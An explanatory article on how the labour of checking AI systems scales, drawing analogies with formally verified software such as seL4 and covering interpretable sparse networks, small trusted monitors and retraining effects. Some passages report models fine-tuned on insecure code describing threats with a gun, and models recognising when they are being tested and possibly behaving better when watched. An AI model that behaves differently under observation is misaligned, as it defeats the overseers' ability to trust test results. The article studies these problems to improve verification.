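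Some evidence also suggests interactions inside a single model. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained GPT-4o and 12 open models to write insecure code, then tested them on unrelated subjects. They compared the open models with copies trained on secure code. When asked what it would do if someone betrayed its trust, one model trained on secure code answered "end the friendship", while the copy trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

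Only two of the 12 open models showed this effect in both training runs, and those two models each had more than 200 billion parameters. Across all 13 models, the correlation between size and the effect was 0.67. That fits the premise, but 13 is a small sample, and size clearly isn't the only cause. A version of the largest model without the usual assistant training has the same 671 billion parameters, but it showed the effect in only one of two runs.

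Greater ability can also remove work. A model that understands requests better makes fewer of the mistakes that testers would otherwise have to find.

### Does checking labour grow more slowly?

Catalini, Hui and Wu make the most detailed case for this premise in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026). They argue that computing power keeps lowering the cost of automating a task, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time. They also expect the supply of checkers to shrink, because people become experts partly by doing routine work, and companies that automate this work train fewer people. Using AI to check AI could then create false confidence if both miss the same errors.

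Their paper is a theoretical model, so it shows what follows if verification depends on human time but doesn't measure how often it does. They note that the first widely used AI products were chatbots, image generators and tools for short pieces of code, whose output people can check in seconds.

Proof is the clearest exception to the premise. A proof checker doesn't miss the same errors as the AI system that wrote the proof, and it can check a million lines without a person reading them. The premise is therefore most plausible where only a person can judge the result, and least plausible where someone has already written a precise specification.

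### When does the burden fall?

Suppose the size of an AI system grows by a factor g every year, the effort of checking it grows as its size to the power k, and checkers become p times as productive every year. The hours of work needed to check the newest system as thoroughly as the last one then change each year by a factor of

g^k / p

This model and the numbers that follow are this reference's own arithmetic, not published estimates. If size doubles every year, so that g = 2, the burden changes as follows:

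| k | p = 1 | p = 1.5 | p = 2 | p = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 2.0 | × 1.3 | × 1.0 | × 0.7 |
| 1.2 | × 2.3 | × 1.5 | × 1.1 | × 0.8 |
| 2 | × 4.0 | × 2.7 | × 2.0 | × 1.3 |

With k = 1.2 and productivity rising by 50 per cent a year, the burden is more than eight times as large after five years. If productivity triples every year instead, the burden falls to about a quarter of its original size over the same period. With k = 2, the burden grows even if productivity triples every year.

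Productivity probably depends on AI too. Suppose AI tools improve along with the systems they help to check, so that each doubling in system size multiplies productivity by the same factor. The burden falls if that factor is more than 2 for k = 1, 2.3 for k = 1.2, or 4 for k = 2. Faster AI progress would then make the burden rise or fall more quickly, but wouldn't change which of the two happens.

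Such gains are hard to sustain if people still have to do part of the work, because in the long run it matters more how fast that part grows than how small it is today. Suppose AI takes over 90 per cent of the checking for free, while the remaining 10 per cent grows as fast as the whole task did before. The burden drops to a tenth at once. But if size doubles every year, the burden returns to its old level after 3.3 years with k = 1, 2.8 years with k = 1.2 and 1.7 years with k = 2.

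AI also speeds up building. If builders become three times as productive and checkers only twice as productive, and the amount of work grows equally for both, the ratio of checking time to building time rises by half. Checking can therefore become the slow step even while the hours spent on it fall.

### What is the size of an AI system?

The main weakness of this model is that nobody agrees on how to measure the size of an AI system. Engineers can count the gates in a chip or the lines of code in a kernel. For AI, they could use the number of parameters, the length of the tasks a system can do or the range of its behaviour, and these measures can give very different results.

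Suppose a new model has as many parameters as the old one but can do tasks seven times as long, which is about a year's progress at the rate METR estimated in January 2026. If the effort of checking a model grows as its size to the power k, the effort stays the same when size means the number of parameters. It grows by a factor of 7 with k = 1, about 10 with k = 1.2, and 49 with k = 2 when size means task length.

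The range of behaviour is closer to what testers care about, but its size depends on how they divide it up. In *Coverage-driven alignment*, on the Foretellix CTO Blog, Hollander suggests describing test situations by six features, including the AI's role, what might tempt it to misbehave, and how severe the situation is. If each feature has five possible values, there are 15,625 combinations of values for all six features, but only 375 for pairs of features. A seventh feature raises these numbers to 78,125 and 525. Hollander recommends starting with single features or pairs and choosing values for the other features at random.

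The exponents from kernels don't carry over either, because they relate effort to code or specifications, not to parameters or tasks. To estimate k for AI, researchers would have to choose a measure of size first, then record the hours spent checking several systems to the same standard and compare those hours with the systems' sizes.

### Designing a system so that people can check it

The seL4 team made its kernel easier to prove correct by avoiding interrupts and some features of C. The closest counterpart in AI is a network that developers train to be easier to understand.

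Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI built such networks for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They forced most of the weights to be zero, so each unit has few connections. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They looked for the smallest part of a network that could do a given task. These parts were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted text equally well. One network needed only nine connections to work out whether a piece of text in a program should end with a single or a double quotation mark.

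Understanding a network this well lets researchers predict its mistakes. Another of the networks had to decide whether to close one or two brackets at the end of a list. It did this by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, so the researchers expected a long list to dilute the signal. The network did make mistakes on long lists, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability.

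*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) goes further and finds explanations for many single weights, which isn't possible for ordinary networks.

Designing AI to be checked sacrifices far more efficiency than it did for seL4, whose message passing is only about 10 per cent slower than that of a similar unproved kernel. Gao and colleagues call their networks extremely inefficient and think they are unlikely ever to match the best models. They also found it hard to keep the networks understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. Explaining how the networks did three deliberately simple tasks took a researcher about a day per task. Researchers have built AI systems designed to be checked, but nobody has shown that the approach works for a model people would want to use.

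### Keeping the trusted part small

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) cited seL4 as a reason to build AI on proved foundations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) applies the idea to the computers that would monitor whether countries follow AI rules. Their operating system could omit many drivers and the graphical interface, leaving much less code to secure. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) draws on the cost of seL4 and CompCert. It recommends building software from carefully reviewed modules and proving the guarantees that selected modules rely on from one another, instead of proving whole applications.

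For an AI system that controls a machine, the trusted part can be a simple backup controller and a check that triggers it. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a design of this kind. Suppose an AI system fills a 1,000-litre tank at up to 10 litres per second, and the backup needs three seconds to close the valve. If the check runs once a second, it has to allow for 10 litres before the next check and 30 litres while the valve closes, so it must switch to the backup whenever the tank holds more than 960 litres. As long as the sensor and the valve work, the tank won't overflow, and nobody has to understand the AI system to verify this.

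Companies have already built much of what they need for software. AWS's isolation component protects customers' data no matter what runs inside their virtual machines. Some of ARIA's new projects aim to contain AI agents in a similar way.

But a small trusted part prevents only the harm that has to pass through it. Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, cites an analysis that attributes about 20 per cent of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave most of the risk. He also points out that someone using a chatbot over the internet can't tell whether a proof describes the system that is answering. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes cryptographic authentication as a solution, but concedes that people would also have to trust the hardware.

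### Proving properties of an abstract description

Proving integrity for seL4 took little effort because the team could use the abstract specification and ignore the C code. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, suggest a similar shortcut for AI. Engineers can specify that the whole car keeps a minimum distance from any object, rather than specifying how a network should recognise pedestrians. The distance requirement is much easier to write down, but proving it requires a model of the road and everyone on it.

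Such a model can be cautious instead of exact. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of checking whether a virus could infect people. A program would compare every protein of the virus with every protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it in, without simulating a human body. This check would also rule out some useful gene therapies, and it covers only one kind of harm. Dickson mentions another, in which someone inserts a dangerous sequence directly into human DNA.

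The bigger problem is showing that the AI system matches the abstract description. seL4 has a refinement proof for this, but nobody has such a proof for a large language model. A gatekeeper that checks each proposed action can partly replace the proof, but only if the action's effects can be predicted.

One advantage of this approach over seL4's is that a proof covering the gatekeeper but not the network's weights stays valid when developers replace the network. Developers could therefore spread the cost of the world model and the safety specification over several generations of AI.

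### Checking again after each change

AI developers have to repeat their tests whenever they retrain a model, just as the seL4 team has to update its proofs whenever it changes the kernel. Catalini and colleagues therefore treat alignment, meaning that an AI system does what people intend, as ongoing maintenance rather than a task developers finish once.

Hollander proposes that when testers find a serious fault, developers return to the last saved version of the model without it, change the training, and test the result under demanding conditions, repeating this until the fault no longer appears. AI companies already retrain and retest their models, he says, but they should also keep a map of the situations they have tested, so that each fault leads to new tests for related situations. He presents this as an analogy with chips and self-driving cars, not as a proven method, and concedes that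 it could be slow and expensive. Dividing training into shorter phases would help, because developers would lose less work when they go back.

AI developers have one advantage over chip makers. As Harvard Edge's *Week 13* (2024) notes, nobody can patch a chip's circuits after manufacture, whereas a company can replace a faulty model on its servers within hours. That makes it reasonable to leave some faults to fix later, provided they can be reversed and aren't hard to notice. Developers lose this advantage once people have downloaded a model's weights.

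### A trained network has no designed modules

Seshia and colleagues noted in 2016 that engineers had theories for combining digital circuits into larger designs but no such theories for AI systems. The software around a model can still be divided into modules. The model itself has layers, but no engineer has decided what each layer should do or what it may assume about the others.

Hollander describes how developers of self-driving cars cope with the same problem, now that they often train one network to handle everything from camera to steering. They divide up the situations instead of the system, for example by weather, type of road and behaviour of other drivers. This shows them where they have tested too little, but it doesn't save work the way modules do, because a car that passes every test in rain and every test at night may still fail on a rainy night.

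### Retraining can have effects anywhere

Retraining can leave most of a model's parameters unchanged. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* that a common kind of retraining, in which a model learns from rewards or preferences, changed only 5 to 30 per cent of the parameters in the ten models they studied. But the changes were spread over nearly all of the tables of numbers that make up a model, so testers couldn't identify an unchanged part to skip.

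The seL4 team can usually list the invariants that a change affects, but AI developers can't tell from the training data which behaviours to test again. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that even harmless-looking training data, such as examples of aesthetic preferences, has caused misbehaviour on other subjects, and that researchers still disagree about why.

Schreiber and Goldstein offer a partial solution, which is to stop training early. In five of the seven training runs where the misbehaviour appeared, this would have avoided it while preserving at least 90 per cent of what the model had learned about the task. But they found the right moment to stop by testing about eight saved versions from each run, so this solution requires more checking.

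### Models can recognise tests

Unlike chips, language models often detect that they are being tested. In 2025, Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of runs on some tests. Later that year, Anthropic reported that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), which cites both results, showed 12 models 413 tests and 333 records of real use and asked which were which. Given one random test and one random record of real use, the weakest models would pick out the test about 76 per cent of the time and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, about 89 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models in the study were each better at this than the same company's older ones.

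These numbers measure whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they notice unprompted or behave differently as a result. The records of real use came from public sources and may not resemble a company's actual traffic. But Li and colleagues cite several experiments from 2025 and 2026 in which models' behaviour on safety tests changed when researchers altered the internal signals linked to recognising tests. These results are good reason to take the problem seriously, though nobody knows how much it distorts ordinary test results.

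Passing tests is weaker evidence of safety if the model can recognise them. Passing 30,000 tests normally rules out a failure rate above one in 10,000. If a model recognises 90 per cent of the tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 3,000 are informative, and passing them rules out only a rate above one in 1,000. The developer needs 100 times as many tests if the model recognises 99 per cent of them as if it recognises none, and no number is enough if it recognises them all.

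Hollander accepts that his methods stop working once a system deliberately adapts to its tests. He hopes developers can catch such behaviour earlier by testing versions saved throughout training for signs that a model behaves better when its inputs suggest it is being watched. He acknowledges that this works only if the behaviour develops gradually and the early versions can't already detect the tests. He is more confident about the monitors and barriers around a model, because engineers can test those thoroughly even if the model can detect the test.
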